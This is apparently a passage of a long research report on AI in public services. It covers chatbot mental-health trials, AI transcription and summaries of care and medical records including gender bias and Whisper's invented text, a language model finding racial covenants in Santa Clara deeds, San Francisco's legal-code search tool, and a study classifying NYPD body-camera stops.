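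*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) looked for longer-term effects. The researchers randomly assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play games without AI, and checked daily that they had done so. After three weeks, they found no significant overall effect on people's social lives. Those who most wanted company were more inclined to see the chatbot as human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships. The chatbot may therefore substantially affect the loneliest users' social lives even if the average effect is near zero.

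The largest of these studies is a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), with 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They randomly assigned participants to type or speak to ChatGPT, and to discuss personal matters or not. These conditions had fairly small and mixed effects. The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, saw less of others and depended on it more.

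Participants in the trial chose how much they used ChatGPT, so the link between heavy use and loneliness does not show that chatbots make people lonely. Heavy use may have kept people away from their friends, or people with few friends may have had more reason to talk to a chatbot. The trial also had no comparison group of people who did not use ChatGPT.

### A chatbot or nothing

Comparing a therapy with a waiting list is a poor way to measure the value of the therapy's content, but it resembles the choice many users face. Nearly 75% of the people who received Therabot were having no other treatment, according to The Brighter Side of News' *World’s first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide ‘gold-standard’ care*. If attention and hope made some of them less depressed, that was still a benefit. The trial is fairly good evidence that a supervised chatbot is better than waiting for an adult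 with moderate depression and no therapist, at least for a month.

The evidence for general chatbots is much weaker. It consists mostly of surveys, such as one of more than 1,000 Replika users that Moore and colleagues cite, in which some said the chatbot had helped them not to act on suicidal thoughts. Those reports deserve some weight because prevented suicides do not show up in lawsuits. But the survey included only surviving users who had kept using the product. Least is known about the users in the greatest danger, because the Therabot trial excluded them and the tests of chatbot replies to them did not measure outcomes.

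The alternative to a chatbot is rarely no support at all. Without one, a distressed person might call a helpline, tell a sister or see a doctor. If the chatbot relieves enough distress to make such help seem unnecessary, it could leave the person worse off even if every conversation was pleasant. If it persuades the person to seek that help, the benefit could be larger than any direct effect of the conversations. A study that measured only symptoms would not detect either effect.

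A health service could test this directly by randomly offering a chatbot with crisis monitoring to some people already waiting for treatment, leaving the others with the usual arrangements, and recording emergencies and contact with human helpers in both groups. If 1% of those waiting needed emergency care and the chatbot reduced that to 0.8%, the trial would need about 35,000 people in each group, according to the formula used for the Kenyan trial. OpenAI has more than a million users a week who show signs of suicidal planning, so it could find enough participants more easily than a hospital, but it would need their consent and an independent team to run the trial.

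## Transcribing and summarising care records

When a doctor or social worker uses a language model to write up a visit, other staff may rely on the text for years. The person it describes may never see it, whereas someone who confides in a chatbot can read its replies.

### From a conversation to a decision about care

Suppose a social worker visits a woman of 84 who has started having falls. An app on the social worker's phone records their conversation. A speech recogniser turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model condenses the transcript into a draft assessment. The social worker corrects the draft and files it. A manager who has never met the woman then reads the assessment, or another model's summary of her whole file, and decides how many hours of help she will get.

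Every step can introduce an error. The speech recogniser may get the name of a drug wrong or add a sentence that nobody spoke. The summary may leave out a fall or make it sound minor. A careful social worker will probably notice an invented diagnosis, but a missing fact is harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. By the time the manager reads the file, there may be nobody who remembers the conversation well enough to correct the record.

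Rickman (2025) points out in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* that a care file can contain decades of notes, too many for staff to read, and that people have come to avoidable harm because workers did not know what was in those people's files. An accurate AI summary could prevent some of that harm.

### The same notes about a man and a woman

Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, ran a swap test on real records from a London local authority, in which social workers described older people's needs between 2010 and 2020. Rickman left out notes that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and used Meta's Llama 3 to swap the gender of the person described in each remaining note. After discarding pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length, Rickman had 617 left.

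Four models summarised both versions of every note at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were small open models from 2024. The other two, BART and T5, were 2019 models used as benchmarks. Rickman used two programs to score how positive the wording was, and rejected a third because it scored otherwise identical notes differently for men and women. Rickman also counted words on particular themes, then compared individual words, correcting for the thousands of comparisons.

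Gemma's wording was more positive for women on both scores. Councils allocate care according to need, so a summary that makes someone's situation sound better can lead to them getting less help. The counts below show how often each model used terms from three themes.

| | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
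| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Each column covers 3,702 summaries, so Gemma used about one more physical health term for men than for women in every five or six summaries. That average gap is small, but the gap was much larger for some words. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. Of its 19 uses of "disabled", 18 were about men. "Despite" appeared more often for women, typically in statements that a woman was managing well despite her impairments. Gemma also tended to begin a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") and a man's by describing the man.

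In one pair of summaries, the man was described as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, while the woman was described as independent and able to maintain her personal care despite her limitations. In another, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Rickman searched for 54 medical terms to check whether the models had invented the men's extra conditions, and found only 18 cases in about 1.6 million opportunities. Gemma had mostly left out details about women rather than invented them about men.

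Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in sentiment, themes or any single word, but the older models showed some. BART ended one woman's summary with the statement that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but omitted this from the man's summary. The word "unwise" appeared too rarely for a statistical test to find a difference, but one such sentence could change how a manager responds to someone.

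### Choosing a model

Since the notes and instructions were identical, a council that chose Gemma over Llama 3 would have received milder descriptions of women's needs, and it might never find out. "He is unable to meet his needs at home" and "she requires assistance" can both be accurate, so checking only for false statements would not reveal the difference. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* concludes that selecting a model is a clinical decision. It is also a decision about fairness, and the staff who buy software may make it without clinical or social work advice.

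Rickman has published the code, so a council can run the test on its own records before buying. It would need to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model, and for each new task. Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content, so the model's good result on care notes does not show that it will do well on other tasks.

Nobody has shown that Gemma's wording would change the care anyone receives. No care worker read the summaries, and a social worker who had met the woman might disregard the summary, although Rickman doubts that a meeting would cancel the effect entirely. The test covered only gender, and the notes came from one area and were at most 500 words long, far shorter than a full file. Researchers could learn more by randomly giving care managers the male or female summary of the same case and asking how much help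 they would approve.

### Invented passages in transcripts

Rickman started from written notes. When the process starts from a recording, the speech recogniser can add mistakes. The best-known example comes from Whisper, a recogniser OpenAI released in 2022. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it in spring 2023 on 13,140 short clips from interviews with Americans, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

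The researchers ran the clips through Whisper twice, because invented text tended to change between runs while correctly transcribed words stayed the same. They then checked by hand the clips where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the human transcript. Whisper's transcripts contained invented phrases or whole sentences for 187 clips, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses invented text that was the same in both runs. Each run produced about 156 transcripts with invented text from nearly 40 hours of recordings, or about four an hour.

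The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. Some described violence, and others contained made-up names, family relationships or illnesses. When a man mentioned that his wife had made a doctor's appointment, Whisper added a remark about a handicap. In other transcripts, it added thanks to the audience for watching, as if the speaker were presenting a video.

Whisper invented text for 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from people without it. Pauses are a likely reason, since clips with longer silences had more invented text. On average, 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for other speakers. Whisper generates text somewhat as a language model does, so when it receives only background noise, it may continue with plausible text. Koenecke and colleagues expect the same problem for very old people and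 people speaking a second language, many of whom use care services. This problem adds to the racial gaps in ordinary speech recognition errors.

Those figures are out of date, since by December 2023 Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 clips. The researchers also found no invented text when they ran these clips through services from five other companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected the clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison would have missed any clips on which only a competitor failed.

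Later tests suggest that the problem is more general. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) presents a recogniser for whispered speech that produced text for 4.5% of files containing only noise, compared with 25% to 36% for four other recent systems. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test by Barański and colleagues in which a later version of Whisper, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% on a different set of sounds, which fell to 27.3% when the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity.

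None of these percentages is comparable with the 1.4%, which came from clips of people talking. A product that cuts out silence before transcription would also avoid many of the errors. But Whisper is still widely used, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained other recognisers on its transcripts. Its faults can therefore also reach products that use those recognisers.

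### What doctors gain

The best evidence of benefit comes from ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft a note for the clinician to correct. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial in *NEJM AI*, assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to continue with their usual methods for two months. Doctors using Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5% relative to those using their usual methods. The reduction with DAX was 1.7%, which could have been due to chance.

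UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users spent 41 seconds less on the average note than before, while the comparison group spent 18 seconds less. The difference is a modest 23 seconds, or less than eight minutes over 20 visits. But the doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, so the saving per recorded visit may have been over a minute.

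A second trial, at the University of Wisconsin, found a larger effect. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes how 66 clinicians began using a scribe called Abridge in three waves, in random order. The scribe saved them about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment did not rise significantly, according to Consultant360, a medical publication.

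Burnout scores also improved by about 7% in the Los Angeles trial, even among doctors with DAX, who saved almost no time. A larger, non-randomised study compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 colleagues. Its researchers also thought the time saved was too small to explain the change in burnout, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. Wisconsin clinicians said in interviews that they could concentrate on the patient and had less to keep in their heads. That is a plausible explanation for the improvement, but participants knew they had the tool and rated their own exhaustion, which may have inflated the benefit.

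The trials provide weaker evidence about errors. Los Angeles doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", mostly omissions and wrong pronouns, but they could only report the errors they noticed. The trial also recorded one mild safety event. In Wisconsin, a language model graded 7,966 notes and gave them an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, but a few of the notes could still contain dangerous mistakes. About 98% of the patients preferred to speak English, so the trial provides little evidence about how well the scribe works for patients who prefer another language.

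### Social workers and the people they write about

The British charity CARE (2026) reports that 85 local authorities in Britain use AI transcription in social care. The figure comes from research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The government promotes these tools as a way to save time. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), published in November, highlights a pilot in Swindon that cut the time to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5. The tool particularly helped staff with visual impairments and those whose first language was not English.

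The Swindon pilot also shortened the assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30. The department presents this as a benefit, and it may be one if the social worker used to spend much of the visit typing. But the person being assessed also has an hour less to mention something important. The published figures don't show whether the shorter assessments identified the same needs or led to the same care.

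The Ada Lovelace Institute found that social workers were enthusiastic about the time AI transcription tools saved them. It also found councils' approach to evaluation and ethics "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. In one case, an AI summary stated that a person had expressed suicidal thoughts when they had not. A false entry like that could affect whether a parent keeps a child. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the finding that social workers take full responsibility for the tools but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are. Workers who trust the tools will presumably check less, so the accuracy of a person's record may depend on which social worker visits.

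Medical records have similar errors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that AI scribes had got drug names and diagnoses wrong. The health service uses 27 such tools, and the regulator classes none of them as a medical device. Guillaud (2026) writes in *La transcription automatique en ses limites* that patients often spot the mistakes themselves. Guillaud also cites Charlotte Blease, a researcher at Uppsala University, who says errors are more likely when several people are talking or when the patient has a complex history or limited English. Such patients may also find it harder to get a record corrected.

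### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

Some clinicians use general chatbots for the same work, including at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two chatbots used there, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff shared their instructions for the chatbots in a library, where 79 of the 135 entries were clinical. Of these, 56 were for drafting clinical notes and 17 for summarising a patient's care.

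VA was also piloting an ambient scribe, which it classed as "high-impact". That meant the scribe required testing before use, continued monitoring and additional human oversight. VA did not class the chatbots as high-impact, although staff used them to produce similar notes. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine leads to an existing page, while a chatbot writes new text that can go straight into a patient's record.

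The inspectors searched VA's safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This does not show that the tools were safe, because the system had no category for AI errors and VA had no way to identify notes that a chatbot had helped to write. If VA had discovered that a model had been omitting drug allergies for six months, it could not have found the affected records.

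The inspectors also cited research by Asgari and colleagues in which AI clinical notes had a hallucination rate of 1.5% and omitted 3.5% of relevant sentences. The researchers considered 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions serious, so serious errors of each kind were about equally common, at roughly 0.7% and 0.6%. A clinician who proofreads a note without checking it against the conversation has a reasonable chance of catching the hallucinations but will probably miss the omissions.

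VA accepted the inspectors' recommendations, one of them only in principle, and aims to have rules on clinical use, testing and error reporting by April 2027. The inspectors had themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents, then checked its output against the originals.

### Who saves time and who bears the mistakes

Most of the measured benefits go to staff and their employers. The University of Wisconsin's health system reduced the number of clinicians using human scribes from 250 to 35 and saved $4.4 million. Patients can benefit too. In interviews there, 20 patients described clinicians as more attentive and their notes as easier to follow, though the researchers had invited 856 to take part. Mistakes mainly harm the person in the record, who may get the wrong drug or too little care. Social workers could also face legal or professional action over errors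 in AI-written notes, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*.

An organisation can reduce that imbalance by using some of the time it saves to check drafts. In Swindon, staff could spend half an hour going through each draft with the person it describes and still keep two of the 2.5 hours saved on writing. In Los Angeles, one extra minute of checking per recorded visit would use up most of the time Nabla saved, so the case for the scribe there depends more on relieving exhausted doctors.

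Checking a draft also requires the recording. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning by the legal charity JUSTICE that some transcription tools delete recordings within 30 days as standard. If a parent reads months later in court papers that she talked about suicide, she can then only deny it, and the judge has no recording to check. Deletion can also hurt the social worker, because a parent who did say it can blame the software. Keeping every recording would create privacy risks, but a council could show people the draft while the recording still exists and keep the audio whenever they dispute it.

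## Finding racial covenants in property deeds

In Santa Clara County, California, a language model reads old property deeds to find discriminatory clauses that people wrote into them decades ago. This differs from the uses described so far, in which models write or decide something about a living person.

### Why the clauses are still there

A racial covenant is a clause in a property deed that bars people of certain races from buying, renting or living on the land. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun et al., 2025) quotes a 1940 Santa Clara deed that lets nobody outside "the Caucasian Race" live on the property "except as servants of residents". Such clauses bound every later owner as well as the first buyer. After the US Supreme Court ruled in 1917 that cities could not zone neighbourhoods by race, sellers turned to private contracts instead, and racial covenants became common.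 The Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, promoted them in the 1930s.

In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled in *Shelley v. Kraemer* that courts could not enforce racial covenants, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 made them illegal. Neither changed the deeds themselves, because deed books are permanent records that clerks don't rewrite when the law changes. Buyers can therefore still find a racist clause in the papers for a new house. Daniel Ho, who directs RegLab, the Stanford laboratory behind the project, found one when he bought a house in Palo Alto in 2022, according to StateScoop's *AI solved ‘nearly impossible’ task of finding racial covenants*.

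Starting in 1999, Californians could ask their county to modify a racial covenant in a deed, but Santa Clara County received only a handful of requests. A 2021 law, AB 1466, made the state's 58 counties responsible for finding and redacting the covenants. Each county must search its records, have its lawyers review every covenant it finds, and record a new version of the deed with the covenant blacked out while keeping the original.

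Santa Clara has more than 24 million documents, totaling 84 million pages. In late 2022, two staff members read 89,000 pages and found about 400 covenants. At their pace of about a minute a page, reading everything would take 1.4 million hours. Los Angeles County hired a contractor for seven years at a cost of up to $8.6 million.

### From a scanned page to a redacted deed

RegLab and a Princeton researcher built their system with the county. It starts from scans of the microfiche on which the county kept deeds from before 1980. A text-recognition program turns each page into text. The most popular free program often dropped whole words from older deeds, so the researchers chose another, docTR, which makes smaller mistakes such as "califarnia".

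A language model then reads the text one page at a time. The researchers started with Mistral 7B, a small open model that anyone can download and run, and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on examples of the task. People had marked any racial covenants on 3,801 pages from Santa Clara and from counties in Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania. The researchers used about 80% of these pages for training and kept 739 for testing.

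For each page the model answers yes or no and copies out the clause. Language models give every possible next word a score, and the system converts the scores for "yes" (w₁) and "no" (w₀) into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = exp(w₁) / [exp(w₁) + exp(w₀)]

The system keeps a detected clause only if the confidence is at least 0.75. The model sometimes makes small changes when it copies a clause, so another program looks for the most similar passage on the page and draws a box around it on the scan so that a reviewer can go straight to it.

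Locating the land was harder, because the old deeds contain no modern address or parcel number. One 1916 deed identifies the property as a lot on a map the county recorded in 1896, and gives the map's book and page. A second language model, GPT-4o mini, extracts such references, and the system looks up the maps in the county surveyor's records. This method located 79% of the properties to within several blocks. The researchers checked 50 locations by hand and found no mistakes.

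Staff in the recorder's office review each flagged clause and send it to the county's lawyers, who approve, correct or reject the redaction. If they approve it, the recorder files the redacted version and keeps the original. By November 2024 the county had recorded 4,500 of the 7,500 covenants the model found, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers use AI to map racial covenants within Santa Clara County* (2024).

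### What the search cost

The 2025 version of the study covers 5.2 million pages, and the journal version, *AI for scaling legal reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), covers 7.2 million. Both compare the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's general models of the time and with one person reading the pages.

| | 5.2 million pages | 7.2 million pages |
|---|---|---|
| One person reading | 9.9 years, $1.4 million | 13.6 years, $1.9 million |
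| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.6 days, $47,944 | 5 days, $65,998 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.6 days, $13,634 | 5 days, $18,768 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 6 days, $258 | 7.3 days, $356 |

The estimate for a human reader is optimistic, because it assumes someone who reads day and night for California's minimum wage of $16 an hour. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 43 years to read the 5.2 million pages.

The $258 covers only the rental of processors to run the fine-tuned model. It excludes text recognition, which took another 215 hours on four processors. If the $258 paid for a single processor, text recognition would have cost about $1,500 at the same hourly rate. The figure also excludes the researchers' time, the labelling and the legal review. If a lawyer spent ten minutes on each of 7,500 finds, the review would take 1,250 hours and cost far more than the search. Even so, the system is much cheaper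 than reading every page, and other counties can use the trained model for free.

The fine-tuned model was also more accurate than the alternatives on the test pages.

| | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.913 | 0.971 | 28.9% |
| Keyword search allowing for misspellings | 0.992 | 0.898 | 2.2% |
| GPT-3.5, given two examples | 0.926 | 0.961 | 23.9% |
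| Fine-tuned Mistral | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0% |

A keyword search misses "Caucasian" when the text-recognition program has produced "Causasan", and it can match a racial term by chance inside a garbled word. GPT-3.5 mostly went wrong by inventing covenants that were not on the page. The researchers ran this comparison in mid-2024, and today's general models would probably do better even without special training.

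### A rare clause in a very large archive

About one page in 700 contains a covenant (roughly 7,500 covenants in 5.2 million pages). If the model wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other pages (about 5,200), about four in ten of all its flags would be wrong.

The test could not have detected an error rate that low, because few of its pages lacked a covenant. More than 70% contained one, and the published error rates imply that only about 180 did not. The table below shows what different false-positive rates would mean for the test pages and the archive, assuming the model finds 99% of covenants in both.

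| False-positive rate | Precision on the test pages | False flags in the archive | Precision in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100% | 52 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 520 | 93% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 5,200 | 59% |
| 1% | 99.7% | 52,000 | 13% |

With a perfect score on 180 pages, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.7% at 95% confidence. Across the archive, that rate would produce nearly 90,000 false positives.

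The test pages also differed from the archive in content, since those from Santa Clara all dated from before the 1940s. When the researchers ran the model on the full collection, it wrongly flagged some deeds from the 1960s and 1970s, including "fair housing" clauses that forbade owners to discriminate by race. The training data contained nothing like them. More than 90% of these false flags had a confidence below 0.75, while no known covenant did, so the researchers discarded everything below that level. They also discarded any result containing the phrase "fair housing".

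They then checked 200 of the remaining finds at random, and two were wrong. This puts precision in the archive at about 99% (95% confidence interval 96.4% to 99.7%), so between about 20 and 270 of the 7,500 finds are probably mistakes. This implies that the model wrongly flagged only about one page in 70,000. The sample is much better evidence than the perfect test score because it came from the pages the county had to search.

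The 28.9% for keyword search needs similar caution, because the researchers chose many of the labelled pages for containing racial terms or having fooled an earlier version of the model. A keyword search would wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary deeds, most of which never mention race. But even at 2.2%, the search that allows for misspellings would produce about 114,000 false flags across 5.2 million pages. Ho told StateScoop that the team abandoned that search because reviewing the false flags would cost too much.

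### Covenants the search missed

The sample of 200 finds does not measure recall. Estimating recall requires reading pages that the model did not flag. If the model had missed 1,000 covenants, a reader would have to read about 5,200 unflagged pages, on average, to find one. An easier check would be to run the model on the 89,000 pages that county staff had already read and count how many of the staff's 400 or so covenants it finds.

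The test result of 0.994 probably overstates how well the model performs. Most of the labelled covenants came from pages that the researchers had picked by keyword, so covenants with unusual wording were less likely to be in the test. In the 1920s, for example, Michigan's supreme court accepted that a ban on buyers "injurious to the locality" excluded African Americans, although the clause never mentioned race. A tired human reader might also miss such a clause. Other covenants are on scans too smudged for any program to read.

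The search also covered only about 6% of the county's pages. The researchers left out deeds from before 1902, which are handwritten, because no text-recognition program they tried could read them. They left out records from after 1980 because those contain social security numbers. The earliest covenant they found dates from 1907 and the latest from 1974, so they probably searched the right decades. But most of those they found from after 1970 were older deeds that someone had refiled for reference, and later records may contain more of these copies. The law also covers restrictions based on religion, family status and other characteristics, which the researchers did not search for.

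Neither kind of error does much harm here. A clause flagged by mistake takes up a few minutes of a lawyer's time, and a missed covenant leaves the deed as it was, with the owner still free to ask for a change. Reviewers can also usually agree on whether a clause bars people by race, which they could not do with a standard as vague as whether a grant is wasteful.

### Developers and the share of homes

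The finds also make it possible to write a history of the county that nobody could write before. Ten developers were responsible for about a third of the covenants. Local histories mention one of them, Thomas Herschbach, as a builder who donated a church roof, but the search connected him with more than 160 deeds with racial covenants. Joseph Eichler, a developer who built many homes in Palo Alto, refused to use covenants, which suggests that the others had a choice. The city of San Jose owned a cemetery that sold at least 50 burial plots for white people only, although historians usually describe covenants as a private substitute for discrimination by the state.

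Use of racial covenants peaked at more than 600 in 1928 and fell by nearly 75% after the 1948 ruling. Some sellers kept adding them for years, even though no court would enforce them.

A count of deeds understates how many homes were affected, because one deed can cover a whole neighbourhood. A single covenant applied to all 196 homes in Southgate, a Palo Alto neighbourhood. In the 2025 version, Surani and colleagues counted lots rather than deeds. They found 412 covenants that covered whole neighbourhoods, with a total of 18,871 lots. Deeds for several lots added 5,354, and deeds for single lots added 5,612. Removing 5,315 duplicates left 24,522 lots, equal to 27% of the 92,315 dwellings that the 1950 census recorded in the county.

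The 2026 version raises the estimated share to one in three. It reports about 8,600 deeds, only 1,100 more than before, but a few more covenants covering whole neighbourhoods could account for the rise. Comparing lots with dwellings gives only a rough figure, since a block of flats may stand on one lot and some lots were never built on. The researchers thought their first estimate was more likely to be too low than too high.

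### Whether redaction repairs any harm

Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons for removing racial covenants even though no court will enforce them. The words are insulting, and many of the clauses contain racial slurs. The covenants may also still signal who is welcome in a neighbourhood. In 2002 a man in Richmond, Virginia, refused to sell his home to an African American woman, citing the covenant.

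Carol Rose, a legal scholar who co-wrote a leading book on covenants, objects to mass redaction because it could erase the evidence, and compares it to Stalin deleting a rival from the record. Surani and colleagues reply that the Californian law preserves the originals. This is a good answer to the charge of erasure, but originals in county offices are hard to consult. California charges for copies of deeds, and buying the 5.2 million pages might have cost the researchers more than $13 million. The public can therefore learn more from the map of covenants than from the archive alone.

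Another objection is that counties would do more good by spending the money on housing. This objection is weaker when searching is cheap, although lawyers still have to be paid. Redaction spares future buyers an insult, but it does nothing for a family that a covenant kept out in 1935, or for grandchildren who might have inherited the house. The map might eventually help them more, if researchers use it to measure what they lost by being excluded.

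### Other counties

RegLab has since worked with San Francisco, Yolo County and researchers at the University of Nevada. The team reports that the model performs well in these places without further training, but gives no separate error rates for them. Yolo County (2026) announced in March that it had modified 1,172 documents, affecting about 8,187 parcels of land. It had applied text recognition to more than 2.3 million documents, according to Davis Vanguard's *Yolo County Reports Progress Removing Discriminatory Language from Property Records* (2026). Neither account mentions the Stanford model, so it is unclear how much of the work used it.

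Some counties chose other methods. The San Mateo County Assessor-County Clerk-Recorder's *Restrictive Covenant Program Implementation Plan* called for processing about 25 million documents with text-recognition and redaction software the county already had. Sacramento adopted much the same plan for its 23 million. A free model doesn't help a county whose deeds are still on paper or microfiche, or whose scans are in a supplier's system that doesn't allow bulk copying. *Racist language may still lurk in your property documents* (Guzman-Lopez, 2026) reported that California's counties had still not finished the job in October 2026.

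### San Francisco's forgotten reports

RegLab also built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), a tool for searching laws. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes how STARA divides a legal code into separate provisions and attaches the definitions, headings and cross-references needed to understand each one. A language model then decides whether each provision meets the user's description. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that STARA found nearly everything it should have in federal law on tasks such as listing crimes, but that nobody had tested it on surveys of all fifty states.

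San Francisco's city attorney used STARA to find every law that requires a city department to write a report. The city's codes and resolutions contain about 16 million words, and STARA found 528 such duties. The city's legislators could amend 488 of them. City lawyers asked departments which reports were still useful, then proposed deleting 140 duties and changing 34, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025). One duty was to report on the placement of newspaper racks, all of which the city had removed. In a separate search for official commissions, STARA helped find all 111 that the city knew about and 33 more.

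The proposals reached the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, as a single 362-page ordinance. Mission Local (2026) reported in June that the board's clerk could not always work out what the ordinance changed, and that the official summary omitted some of the changes. Supervisor Myrna Melgar used another language model, Claude, to help her understand it. The board postponed the vote by two weeks.

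Reading a law can establish whether it requires a report, but deciding whether the city still needs that report is a political judgment. The ordinance also cut audits of the city's surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years, which one supervisor opposed on civil liberties grounds. Before the vote, the sponsors restored requirements to report on sexual harassment and to share data on domestic violence. Mission Local (2026) reported that the ordinance passed by seven votes to four in July with the change to surveillance audits still in it. San Francisco's supervisors had to accept or reject well over a hundred changes in one vote, whereas lawyers in Santa Clara approve each redaction separately.

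## Reviewing police body-camera recordings

New York City has to search video from police body cameras, which is harder than searching deeds for racial covenants. Reviewers can usually agree on whether a deed contains a covenant, but with the video they often have to judge whether someone was free to walk away. In 2013 a federal court ruled in *Floyd v. City of New York* that the city's police department (the NYPD) had violated the US Constitution by stopping people on the street without reasonable suspicion and by racial profiling. The court ordered reforms, including body cameras, and appointed an independent monitor to check that officers comply.

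### Stops that leave no report

New York law sorts encounters with the police into four levels. At Level 1, an officer asks for information. At Level 2, the officer can ask accusatory questions, but the person may still leave. Level 3 is a stop. The person may not leave, and the officer needs reasonable suspicion and must write a report. Level 4 is an arrest or a summons. If an officer detains someone and labels the video Level 2, there is no stop report and little chance that anyone will review the stop. The monitor's studies found that as few as 17% of the stops mislabelled as Level 2 in 2023 were legal.

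Officers recorded about 4.7 million videos of encounters in 2023, according to the report the current monitor filed with the court in April (Denerstein, 2026). The monitor's team reviews about 575 encounters a quarter, or roughly one for every 2,000 videos.

In a study that the court approved in 2021, Voigt, Camp and colleagues tested whether software could help choose which videos people should watch (*What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, 2026). The same team has analysed 1.3 million videos, averaging about 14 minutes each, from two Californian cities. If New York's are as long, watching a year's worth would take about 1.1 million hours, a year of full-time work for more than 500 people.

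### How the software classifies an encounter

The researchers used three sets of recordings:

- 1,702 encounters from March to May 2022, which retired judges had assessed for CUNY ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), a companion study by the City University of New York.
- 1,156 encounters from 2022 to 2024 that officers had labelled Level 2 and the monitor's team had then reviewed.
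- 1,770 stops from 2023, with 3,695 videos, in which officers had reported asking for consent to a search.

Axon, whose platform stores the videos, supplied automatic transcripts, and professional transcribers corrected 341 of them. The automatic transcripts had about 31 errors per 100 words when compared with the corrected versions. Their speaker labels were so inaccurate that the researchers called them largely unusable.

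The study mostly used methods other than large language models. Its main classifier was a support vector machine, a much older method. It gives a weight to each common word or phrase of up to three words, adds up the weights for a transcript, and classifies the encounter as a stop if the total is high enough. The researchers set the weights using encounters that the judges or the monitor's team had already classified. They also trained two small language models, DistilBERT and ModernBERT, which can classify text but are not built to write it. The analysis of consent searches relied mainly on keywords and fixed patterns, and no part of the study used a conversational model such as GPT.

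| Task | Support vector machine | Better of the two language models |
|---|---|---|
| Telling reported stops from low-level encounters | 91.0% | 88.9% |
| Finding unreported stops among encounters labelled Level 2 | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| Telling all stops from low-level encounters | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| Telling unconstitutional stops from lawful ones | 71.6% | 70.2% |

The researchers balanced each test so that guessing would score 50%. The older method probably performed competitively because there were fewer than 3,000 training examples. The researchers did not test a current open model, which might do better and could run on their own computers, as the police data required.

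Better transcripts might help too. On the third task, accuracy was 87.6% for corrected transcripts and 81.2% for automatic ones. But that comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because all the corrected transcripts came from the judges' sample, where stops were easier to recognise.

### The gain over random viewing

The monitor's team had found 216 unreported stops among the 1,156 encounters labelled Level 2. Voigt and colleagues simulated an audit in which reviewers watched the encounters that models rated most likely to be stops. The models had not been trained on the encounters they rated.

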